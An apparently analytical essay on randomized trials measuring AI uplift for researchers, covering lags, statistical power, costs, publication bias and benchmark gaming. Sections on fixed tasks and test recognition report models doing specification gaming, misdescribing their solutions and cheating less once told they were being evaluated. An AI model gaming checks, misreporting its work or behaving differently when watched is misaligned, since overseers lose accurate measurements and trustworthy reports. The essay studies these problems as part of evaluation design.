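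The contrast with staff at AI companies is much greater. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and some were building tools to keep track of it. A social scientist trying an agent for two months is still learning what it can do, so the effect on that person is a poor estimate of how much a better model would help an AI researcher who already manages several agents.

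Anthropic's trial is more informative about how long extra activity takes to become finished work. AI researchers could also start more projects without finishing more of them. But many of their experiments take days instead of months, so a gain might show up sooner.

An AI company could adapt the design by randomly choosing which of its staff receive a new model first. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the two groups could differ greatly in how much they used the new model. In Hua's study, 82% of the Fable users' pull requests named the model during its first three days, although Hua selected these people because they had used it. If 80% of the early group used the new model and nobody else did, the trial would need about 1.6 times as many participants as if the whole early group had used it. But the company would have to withhold a useful tool from half its researchers long enough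 to measure a difference. Colleagues also share code and results, so the late group would benefit from the new model before receiving it, and the trial would understate the gain.

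## Getting results before the models are out of date

A trial measures the effect of the models its participants used, and companies have usually released better ones by the time the result is published. The lag between the release of the tested models and publication comes from designing the trial, recruiting participants, collecting and analyzing the data, and getting the results through review. Design and recruitment add to the lag only if they happen after the models come out, so an organization with a trial ready to start can avoid most of the delay from these two stages.

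### Dates for five trials

The table covers four trials already described and a biology trial that tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The lag runs from the release of the newest model that participants could use at or near the start. For the best public model, the table follows METR's time horizons up to early 2026. After that it follows an index kept by the research institute Epoch AI, whose top scorers were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

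| Trial | Models tested (release) | Data collected | Published | Best public model by then | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | o3 or Grok 4 | 4.5 |
| Biology trial | o3 (April 2025), Opus 4 (May 2025) and others | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 8.9 |
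| METR's second developer trial | Developers' choice; GPT-5 (August 2025) was new at the start | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic's social-science trial | Claude Code; Opus 4.6 (February 2026) was new at the start | Six months from March 2026 | Late 2026 | A Fable 5 or GPT-6 model | 8 or more |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Fable 5 (June 2026) | Between June and November 2026 | November 2026 | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.7 |

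Data collection is often a small part of the lag. The biology trial's laboratory sessions took eight weeks, and the results were published almost six months later. In METR's pilot, each participant worked for eight hours, but the result came out nearly six months after Fable 5 did. The US government's suspension of the model accounts for at most 19 days of that delay.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind. Of the 16 studies they discussed, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and the paper is dated March 2026, seven months after the last of them.

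Cheaper kinds of evidence than randomized trials arrive sooner, but they can still take weeks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check for runs in which the model cheated. METR also skips some models for lack of staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks and involved interviews with about 15 employees.

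### The biology trial and its lessons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the biology trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, three of which model the core steps of producing a virus. The organizers randomly assigned half of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools on the second group's devices and network. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

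Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

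The trial's results were therefore compatible with either no benefit or a large one. The organizers had planned for 90% power, assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. How far people got was more informative than whether they finished, which is a reason for productivity trials to measure time or progress instead of completion.

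In a note for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that long trials do not fit commercial schedules. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti thinks a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide, and having companies run the benchmarks on each model in between.

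He limits this proposal to decisions that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a released model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can often add them later. The argument applies less well to AI research acceleration. A company can stop using a model in its research, but it cannot undo the progress it has already made. The lag is also counted from the model's release, and the company may have used the model internally for months before then.

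Righetti's second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and needed four people's full attention for over a year. By his estimates, two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true of administrative costs, but another model also needs participants. Dividing the same 153 people into three groups instead of two would widen the confidence interval for the difference between any two groups by about 22%.

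SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory trials, and can help rule out dangerous abilities. Righetti replies that models now beat most new benchmarks within months, so a benchmark's cost per year is closer to a trial's than it looks. Both points can be right, since a benchmark can rule out an ability only while models still fail it.

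Righetti draws three other lessons. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define, so he wants pilots to begin now. He also warns that trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though the models could have used photographs to help them find faults. Finally, he advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because building them can take months. A company that waits for the result adds that time to the lag.

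### How much models change during the lag

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, a lag of *L* months means that the best models' time horizon has grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

That is a factor of about 2.6 after five months and 5.7 after nine. Over the 5.7 months between Fable 5's release and METR's pilot result, it is a factor of three.

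The formula is less exact for the earlier trials, because time horizons grew more slowly for most of the period before 2026. An alternative is to compare the time horizons of individual models. METR estimated about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out as METR's second developer trial began. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the best public model when METR published the trial. That is a fivefold rise, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true factor could be from about 2 to 29. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly.

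The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 4.8 to 6.9 over nine months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

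A nine-month-old trial has not necessarily underestimated uplift by a factor of 5.7. Time horizons come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. So a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced researcher does in eight hours.

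Progress on tasks that a program can score may also not carry over to work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

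Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding and half on choosing experiments and discussing results. If AI makes her coding twice as fast, the whole job takes 75% as long, a speedup of 1.33x. A better model that makes her coding four times as fast raises the overall speedup only to 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, her overall speedup could not exceed 2x, however long the time horizon became.

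Uplift could also grow faster than the time horizon. While a model fails at a kind of task, it may save someone little or no time. Once it can finish the task reliably, they only have to write instructions and check the result, so an eight-hour job might take 30 minutes of their attention. If many of their tasks are about equally long, a modest rise in the time horizon could be enough for the model to do all of them.

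The available measurements do not show which effect is larger. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 about four months apart. At the November rate, time horizon would rise 2.2-fold in that period, and METR's pilot found a 1.8x speedup between the two models. Those numbers are close, but the pilot used a single task that a computer could score. Developers in Hua's study merged only slightly more code after upgrading to newer models.

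### How long a continuous trial takes to detect a rise

Righetti suggests in a footnote that where decisions need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, recruiting new people and observing them as new models come out. Organizers could then look for a trend in uplift instead of comparing two separate trials. How quickly they could find one depends mainly on the number of tasks per month and how fast uplift is growing.

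Suppose the speedup doubles every year, so its natural logarithm grows by ln 2 / 12, or 0.058, per month. This assumption is not extreme. The speedup of METR's returning developers rose by a factor of 1.45 in roughly eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 1.75 over a year, though selection bias and chance make that figure very uncertain.

If participants do *n* tasks a month for *T* months, half of them with AI, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√(*nT*), as before. To get the standard error of the monthly growth, divide this by the standard deviation of the tasks' dates, which is *T*/√12 when the tasks are evenly spread:

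$$\mathrm{SE}_g = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{nT}} \times \frac{\sqrt{12}}{T}$$

For 80% power, the true growth *g* has to be 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for *T* gives

$$T = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2\sigma\sqrt{12}}{g\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/3}$$

With 50 tasks a month and METR's σ of 0.62, a trial would take about 9.5 months to produce a result. By then the speedup would have risen by a factor of 1.73, for example from 1.5x to 2.6x. At the November rate, time horizons would have grown about sixfold.

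More tasks shorten the wait, but *T* is inversely proportional to the cube root of *n*, so halving *T* takes eight times as many tasks. The table assumes that each task takes two hours at $150 an hour.

| Tasks per month | Monthly pay | Months to detect yearly doubling | Total pay by then | Months to detect doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $15,000 | 9.5 | $143,000 | 6.0 |
| 100 | $30,000 | 7.6 | $227,000 | 4.8 |
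| 200 | $60,000 | 6.0 | $361,000 | 3.8 |
| 400 | $120,000 | 4.8 | $572,000 | 3.0 |

Faster growth is easier to detect, so the wait is shortest when a warning is most urgent. But the calculation treats tasks as independent and assumes uplift grows steadily from the first day. It also ignores withholding, which, if it became more common, would flatten the measured trend and lengthen the wait.

Two separate trials can detect a rise in uplift with fewer tasks than one continuous trial, if their timing is lucky. Two trials of 200 tasks each, run six months apart, would have 80% power to detect a yearly doubling, while the continuous trial needs 477 tasks. They need fewer because all their tasks fall on the two dates when uplift differs most. But if uplift starts rising only three months before the second trial, the chance of detecting the rise falls below 30%, and the organizers have to wait for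 a third.

A continuous trial depends less on timing, and it is more sensitive if it starts before the acceleration does. If it has already measured a stable level of uplift very precisely, a trial with 50 tasks a month could detect the start of a yearly doubling after about six months at best. Having that baseline improves detection as much as quadrupling the number of tasks would, but it means paying for perhaps a year or more of results that show no change.

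### Checking the data every month

Monthly data are useful only if someone checks them, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If uplift isn't changing and the organizers test for a trend every month for ten months at the usual 5% significance level, they have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential analysis, common in medical trials, sets stricter thresholds for the individual tests so that the overall false alarm rate stays at 5%.

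The simplest correction divides the 5% equally, giving each of the ten looks a 0.5% level. In the trial with 50 tasks a month, this reduces the chance of detecting a yearly doubling at the tenth look from 85% to 58%. It is better to save most of the 5% for the end. If the first nine looks share one percentage point and the tenth gets the other four, the chance of detection at the tenth look is about 83%.

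Early alarms then require a steep rise, which at the six-month look means an estimated doubling at least every five months or so. That seems a sensible compromise, since a slower rise leaves more time to wait for better data. The organizers have to fix the schedule and thresholds before they see any results, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the false alarms.

### Ways to shorten the lag, and their price

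With rolling enrollment, new people join as others leave, so a trial doesn't have to wait for a full group of recruits. But the measured trend then depends partly on who joins. If participants gradually shifted from people like the new recruits in METR's second trial to people like its returning developers, the measured speedup would rise by 17% even if AI did not change.

A standing pool of participants largely avoids this, because organizers can compare the same people over time. It also saves the work of recruiting. But people in a pool eventually leave, and those who stay get better at using AI. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought comparisons six months apart were very difficult for this reason, even with the same group. Growing skill is part of uplift if the aim is to learn how much faster people work, but it's a source of error when comparing the models themselves.

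Organizers can also settle the tasks, recruitment rules and analysis before a model comes out. Several experts told Paskov and colleagues that groups running trials should share a library of tasks, because each group now bears the cost of writing its own. One suggested having AI agents attempt the tasks first to find faults cheaply. A fixed design saves time on every later trial until its tasks become too easy, but shared libraries may lead everyone to measure what is convenient instead of what matters. The later stages also still take time even with preparation. Active Site wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group, and still took almost six months to publish.

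A fixed design is of limited use if the model changes during the trial. One expert preparing a cybersecurity study found that the same model refused more requests after an unannounced update. In the biology trial, GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Opus 4.1 on day 35. The comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing mixture of models rather than any one model. AI developers could prevent unannounced changes by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until a trial ends. A continuous trial whose control group uses an old model would need that guarantee for years.

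Access before release could shorten the lag the most. METR added GPT-5's time horizon to its list within a day of the model's release. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five kinds of task during ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. Ten days would be too short for a trial of developers' own work, but METR's fixed-task design takes each person only eight hours. At $150 an hour, the roughly 43 people needed to detect a 1.8x speedup would cost about $52,000.

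The organizers would need those people on standby, and the company would have to let dozens of outsiders use an unreleased model. It might prefer to use its own staff, which would make the trial less independent. Early access also often gives the company some control over publication. METR drafted its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The same terms applied to Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations of that model on September 23 and posted them on November 9. By then, METR had published its broader assessment of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that for its more recent view.

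## How far trial results resist optimization

A company that controls access to a model, or can edit what evaluators publish about it, has some influence over a trial, but it can influence a benchmark far more easily by training on similar problems. One reason to pay for trials is that their results should be harder to improve without improving what they measure.

The argument that trial results resist optimization has three premises. The tasks are new and known only to the participants, so nobody can train a model on them beforehand. The measured outcome is the time people spend on work that somebody wants done. If a company raises the measured speedup by making people faster, it has changed the quantity the trial is meant to track.

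The first premise holds during a trial but not for long afterwards. Within months of the end of its first trial, METR gave an AI agent 18 of the trial's tasks, and the agent sometimes found the original developer's solution on GitHub. METR discarded those attempts. Open-source tasks can therefore be used in only one trial, and replacing them each time makes results harder to compare. Tasks from a company's private code would stay secret for longer, but the company itself would know them, and it may have the strongest reason to influence the result.

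The third premise is true only of the work in the trial. A company could make its model good at fixing bugs in popular open-source projects, and developers on those projects really would get faster, but AI research might not. This can happen even if no one tries to game a trial. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Trials tend to use tasks with a clear end point, so ordinary training may raise their results faster than it speeds up research.

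### Saturated benchmarks and gamed ones

Trial results are usually contrasted with saturated benchmarks, on which models score at or near the maximum. Chan and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, all of which Claude Opus 4.6 saturated.

A saturated benchmark can no longer measure progress, since even a far better model could score hardly any higher. Saturation alone does not show that anyone gamed the benchmark, because a model that had become very good at cybersecurity would get the same scores. Signs of gaming would be a much lower score on new problems of equal difficulty, or correct answers with faulty reasoning behind them.

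The evidence against SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, is more direct. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had become a poor measure of progress, partly because models had seen the problems or solutions in training (contamination).

Trials on people's own work avoid both problems better than benchmarks do. A measured speedup has no maximum, and people can bring harder tasks as models improve. But participants can still limit the measured speedup by withholding the tasks that suit AI best.

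### Code that passes tests but is not usable

The second premise, that trials measure time on work somebody wants done, matters because automatic scores can differ widely from people's judgments. In METR's test on tasks from its own trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand. None was ready to merge into the project, including the four that passed every test.

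That was a small study of one model with a basic agent set-up, and METR's staff judged the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

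Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

For a warning signal, whether that gap is growing matters more than its size. If it stayed at 24 points, the benchmark would exaggerate what models can do but still track how fast they improve. METR estimated that the approval rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was even less certain. The study is good evidence that the benchmark overstates how useful models are, but only weak evidence that it also overstates their progress.

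METR does not treat the rejections as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback. A human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. A trial has an advantage here because participants can correct the model as they would in ordinary work, and the trial counts the time this takes.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports more recent results on a benchmark of projects that paid professionals have also completed. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Human Progress's republication of the article gives scores of 16.1% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. AI agents are therefore also getting better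 quickly at satisfying human judges, though from a low level.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which it tuned until the overall pass rate for four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. When the same judge assessed two newer models, it passed far too much of their work. Any such judge may pass work that only looks right. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a 3D design, but had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model. An automatic judge checked once against people may therefore need checking again for every new model, which would remove much of the saving.

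Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they check for one particular solution. This seemed rare in METR's maintainer study. Maintainers looked at AI solutions that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found good solutions to only one of those issues.

### Speed at the expense of quality

A trial can overstate the speedup from AI if, like a benchmark, it treats code as finished once the tests pass. The tasks in METR's agent test had taken their original developers an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes. METR estimated that code that passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human work before it could be merged. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, the measured speedup is 7.8x (78 / 10) when timing stops at passing tests, but about 2.2x (78 / 36) when it continues until the code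 is ready to merge.

METR's first trial counted repairs after review, which is the right approach when reviewers are strict. But many developers now merge their own code without anyone else's approval, as Hua found among Fable 5 users. A participant who accepts whatever the agent produces will look very fast, and a company could encourage this by making its model's work seem more finished than it is.

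Outside reviewers could grade a random sample of work from both groups without knowing which group it came from, as maintainers did for METR. This adds expert labor to an already expensive trial, and it cannot catch defects that appear only months later. In AI research, an error in an experiment might not be noticed until other results depend on it.

### Ways to change the result without changing the model

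A sponsor can influence a trial's result much more easily through the choice of tasks and participants than through the model. The sponsor could raise the measured productivity gain by recruiting people new to a project and giving them self-contained features to build, or lower it by recruiting long-standing maintainers and asking for delicate changes to code they know well. Either trial could still be properly randomized and honestly analyzed.

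Sponsors can also choose which results to publish. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results and possibly omit weak ones. Companies could have reasons to withhold trial results too. If people with AI did much better than AI alone, that could undercut a company's claims about its agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control.

The table shows how much selection could matter if the true speedup is 1.5x and each trial is as precise as Google's, with a standard error of 0.14 on the log scale.

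| Trials run | Typical result if the sponsor publishes only the lowest | Typical result if the sponsor publishes only the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50x | 1.50x |
| 3 | 1.33x | 1.69x |
| 5 | 1.27x | 1.77x |
| 10 | 1.21x | 1.86x |

Registering every trial in advance, with a date by which the result will be public, would expose missing results. The terms of access also matter. For its October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers might never learn of a review that a company vetoed entirely. For its later assessment of research acceleration,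 METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

If a high trial result would trigger new obligations, a company has a reason to keep the result low. Most discussion of gaming is about scores that are too high, because companies like to advertise. Although it is hard to make people faster, a company could easily make them look slower by giving participants a weaker set-up than its own staff use, or too little time to learn the tool. An outside organization that chose the tasks and participants itself would prevent some of this, but it would still depend on the company for access to unreleased models.

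### Fixed tasks with a score

METR's fixed-task pilot is cheaper and quicker than a trial on people's own work, but its results are much less resistant to optimization. Everyone gets the same task and a program measures the result, so a company that learns the task could train a model on it.

Shortcuts are especially likely in speed tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to the title, Fable leads in both the contest and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Such a change can be legitimate but of little use for training anything else.

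In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes a similar problem with a task to make a program run faster. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the timer measured, and tailored its solution to the test data. In other tasks, it misdescribed its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly accused it of cheating. The results come from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them tentative, but they suggest that a person in charge will not necessarily notice a shortcut. In a fixed-task trial, a participant might submit such code in good faith, and the shortcut would count toward the measured speedup.

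Organizers can reduce the risk by keeping the task secret, testing each final script on new data and having an expert read the code. They would also have to replace the task once its details became public. A trial built on fixed tasks could then keep up with new models, though it would need similar upkeep to a good benchmark.

### Whether a model can recognize a trial

A measure is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Telling a test from real use is a different skill, but it also relies on noticing that something is artificial.

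Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. In one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

Real work should give models fewer clues that they are being evaluated, and some evidence supports this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, could distinguish evaluation from real use. The tests simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company. The institute reports that models could not reliably tell records of real use from the same kind of tasks run in its improved test environment, though they could still pick out alignment tests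 when asked. The remaining clues came from the tasks, and a trial on participants' own work uses real tasks.

When a developer fixes a bug in her own project, little in the model's input shows that she is in a trial. Her code and vague request resemble those of other users, and the random assignment and time log are not included. The input might reveal the trial if she mentioned it or if the task list in the project's files described the experiment. A fixed task with a scoring program provides far more evidence of a test. Even when participants do real work, the company that makes the model could identify their accounts if it had supplied them for early access.

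A model's recognition that it is in a trial would affect the groups differently, because the control group uses either no AI or an older model that may be worse at spotting tests. If only the newer model recognized the trial and worked more carefully as a result, the comparison would partly measure its reaction to being tested. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens in productivity trials. Organizers could easily look for it by searching the models' transcripts for remarks about being tested, though a model might notice the test and not mention it.

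### When an accurate result does harm

Publishing a trial's results can be harmful even if the results are hard to game. If a trial showed that one tool made AI researchers twice as fast, every other AI company would learn what to buy or copy. Details would help them more than the headline figure. For example, METR's breakdown of its screen recordings showed how much time developers spent checking AI output and waiting for it, which is useful to anyone who wants to build a faster tool.

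Competition between companies on trial results is more worrying if the results are hard to game. A company that games a benchmark mostly wastes its own effort and misleads people who read the results. But if a company can improve a trial's result only by making AI researchers faster, competing on that result will speed up AI research, which is what the trial was supposed to warn about.

Anthropic gave a related reason for its redactions to METR's assessment, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders cannot easily judge that reason, because a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He thinks Congress should want to see the full version, and supports a proposal to subpoena it.

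Publishing a trial's main result would probably do little harm. Large AI companies have records of how their own staff use AI, and can learn more from these than from a trial of a few dozen outsiders. They also already advertise their AI tools as time-savers. By the time a trial is published, the models it tested are often several months old. The risk is greater for trials that test unreleased models on AI research tasks, because the findings would be new to competitors.

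Organizers could publish the speedup, its confidence interval and the rules for choosing participants, and give the breakdown by task and tool only to a government agency or outside auditor. That would be enough for a warning, but other researchers could no longer reanalyze the full data the way TFD reanalyzed METR's second trial.

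## Deciding whether a result signals faster AI research

A published speedup describes the people and tasks in one trial. To use it as a warning, a reader has to work out what it implies for AI research as a whole, then weigh it against evidence that arrives sooner.

### From task speedup to research speed

If AI makes a share *c* of a researcher's work *u* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, her work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

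$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/u}$$

In its fixed-task pilot, METR found that people reached the same result 1.8x as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If only half of a researcher's work speeds up that much, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8 = 0.78 of the time it took before, a speedup of about 1.29x. Even if that half took no time, she would be only twice as fast overall.

| Share of research time affected | Tasks 1.8x as fast | Tasks 4x as fast | Tasks 10x as fast | Tasks take no time |
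|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.13x | 1.23x | 1.29x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.29x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.5x | 2.3x | 3.1x | 4x |
| 90% | 1.67x | 3.1x | 5.3x | 10x |

A trial measures *u*, so its organizers need a separate estimate of *c*, for example from software that tracks how researchers spend their time. They have to use the share from before the speedup. Once AI makes coding four times as fast, coding falls from 50% of the researcher's time to 20%. Putting 20% into the formula gives 1.18x instead of the correct 1.6x.

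Research also speeds up less than the researchers do, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{speed of research} \approx (\text{speed of researchers})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power stays fixed, making researchers 1.29x as fast makes research 1.15x as fast. To double the speed of research, researchers would have to work 3.5x as fast, which under the bottleneck formula is possible only if AI speeds up at least 72% of their work. A trial result that seems large may therefore imply only a modest acceleration of research. But if AI had doubled the speed of research, a trial on typical research tasks should find a very large effect.

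### What an eightfold rise in code implies

The bottleneck formula assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In July 2026, Kwa dropped that assumption and started from how much code people produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years.

Let *C* be the amount of code a researcher produces and *N* the amount of everything else, such as choosing experiments and discussing results. If coding took half her time before AI, a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas) gives the value of her work as

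$$Y = C^{0.5} \times N^{0.5}$$

In this model she keeps spending half her time on each, so *N* stays the same while *C* rises eightfold. The value of her work rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. That exceeds the 2x limit because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0, neither can replace the other, and the model reduces to the bottleneck formula. For an eightfold rise in code, the model gives the following results.

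| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | at most 2x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

Kwa thinks it implausible that coding is more than 23x as fast or takes less than 17% of researchers' time, which rules out elasticities below 0.5. The uplift barely changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The first row is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck formula. If half of research were a strict bottleneck, researchers could use at most twice as much code and would have no reason to write eight times as much. Either the bottleneck is less strict than the formula assumes, or much of the new code is worth little.

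Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may use more lines to do the same job, so Kwa corrected for this using METR's first trial. Ten developers who had tasks in both groups added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code, for which the model gives an uplift of 2.1x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that the real rise could be closer to 2.5-fold if about half of the remaining code has very little value. The model then gives an uplift of 1.6x.

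Low-value code is harder to correct for than long code because nobody has measured how much of it people produce. With AI, people write tools and tests that they would not have written by hand. In his model, Kwa assumes that people divide their time to maximize research progress, but the developers in METR's first trial chose to use AI even though it slowed them down.

Kwa's best reply is that longer code explains little of the rise in code per person after late 2025. AI already wrote most of the code by then, and code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that earlier level in the next two quarters. Low-value code could explain more of this later rise. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x, which Greenblatt's rule converts to about 1.7x for research as a whole. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. His argument is a good reason to doubt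 a strict 2x limit on uplift, but the evidence that uplift exceeds 2x is weaker.

### What a null result implies

A null result is one that shows no statistically significant speedup. How reassuring it should be depends on the trial's power and on how likely acceleration seemed beforehand.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has sped up the work by at least the amount a trial can detect. The trial has 80% power, and a 2.5% chance of finding a significant speedup when there is none. (The usual 5% level allows another 2.5% for a false slowdown.) In 1,000 such cases, 300 would involve a real speedup, and the trial would miss 60 of them. It would also correctly find nothing in about 682 of the other 700. After a null result, the probability of a speedup is

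$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.975} \approx 0.08$$

If selection bias cuts the power to 30%, trials miss 210 of the 300 real speedups, and a null result lowers the probability of a real speedup only from 30% to 24%.

| Probability before the trial | After a null, 80% power | After a null, 30% power | After a significant speedup, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 24% | 93% |
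| 60% | 24% | 52% | 98% |
| 90% | 65% | 87% | over 99% |

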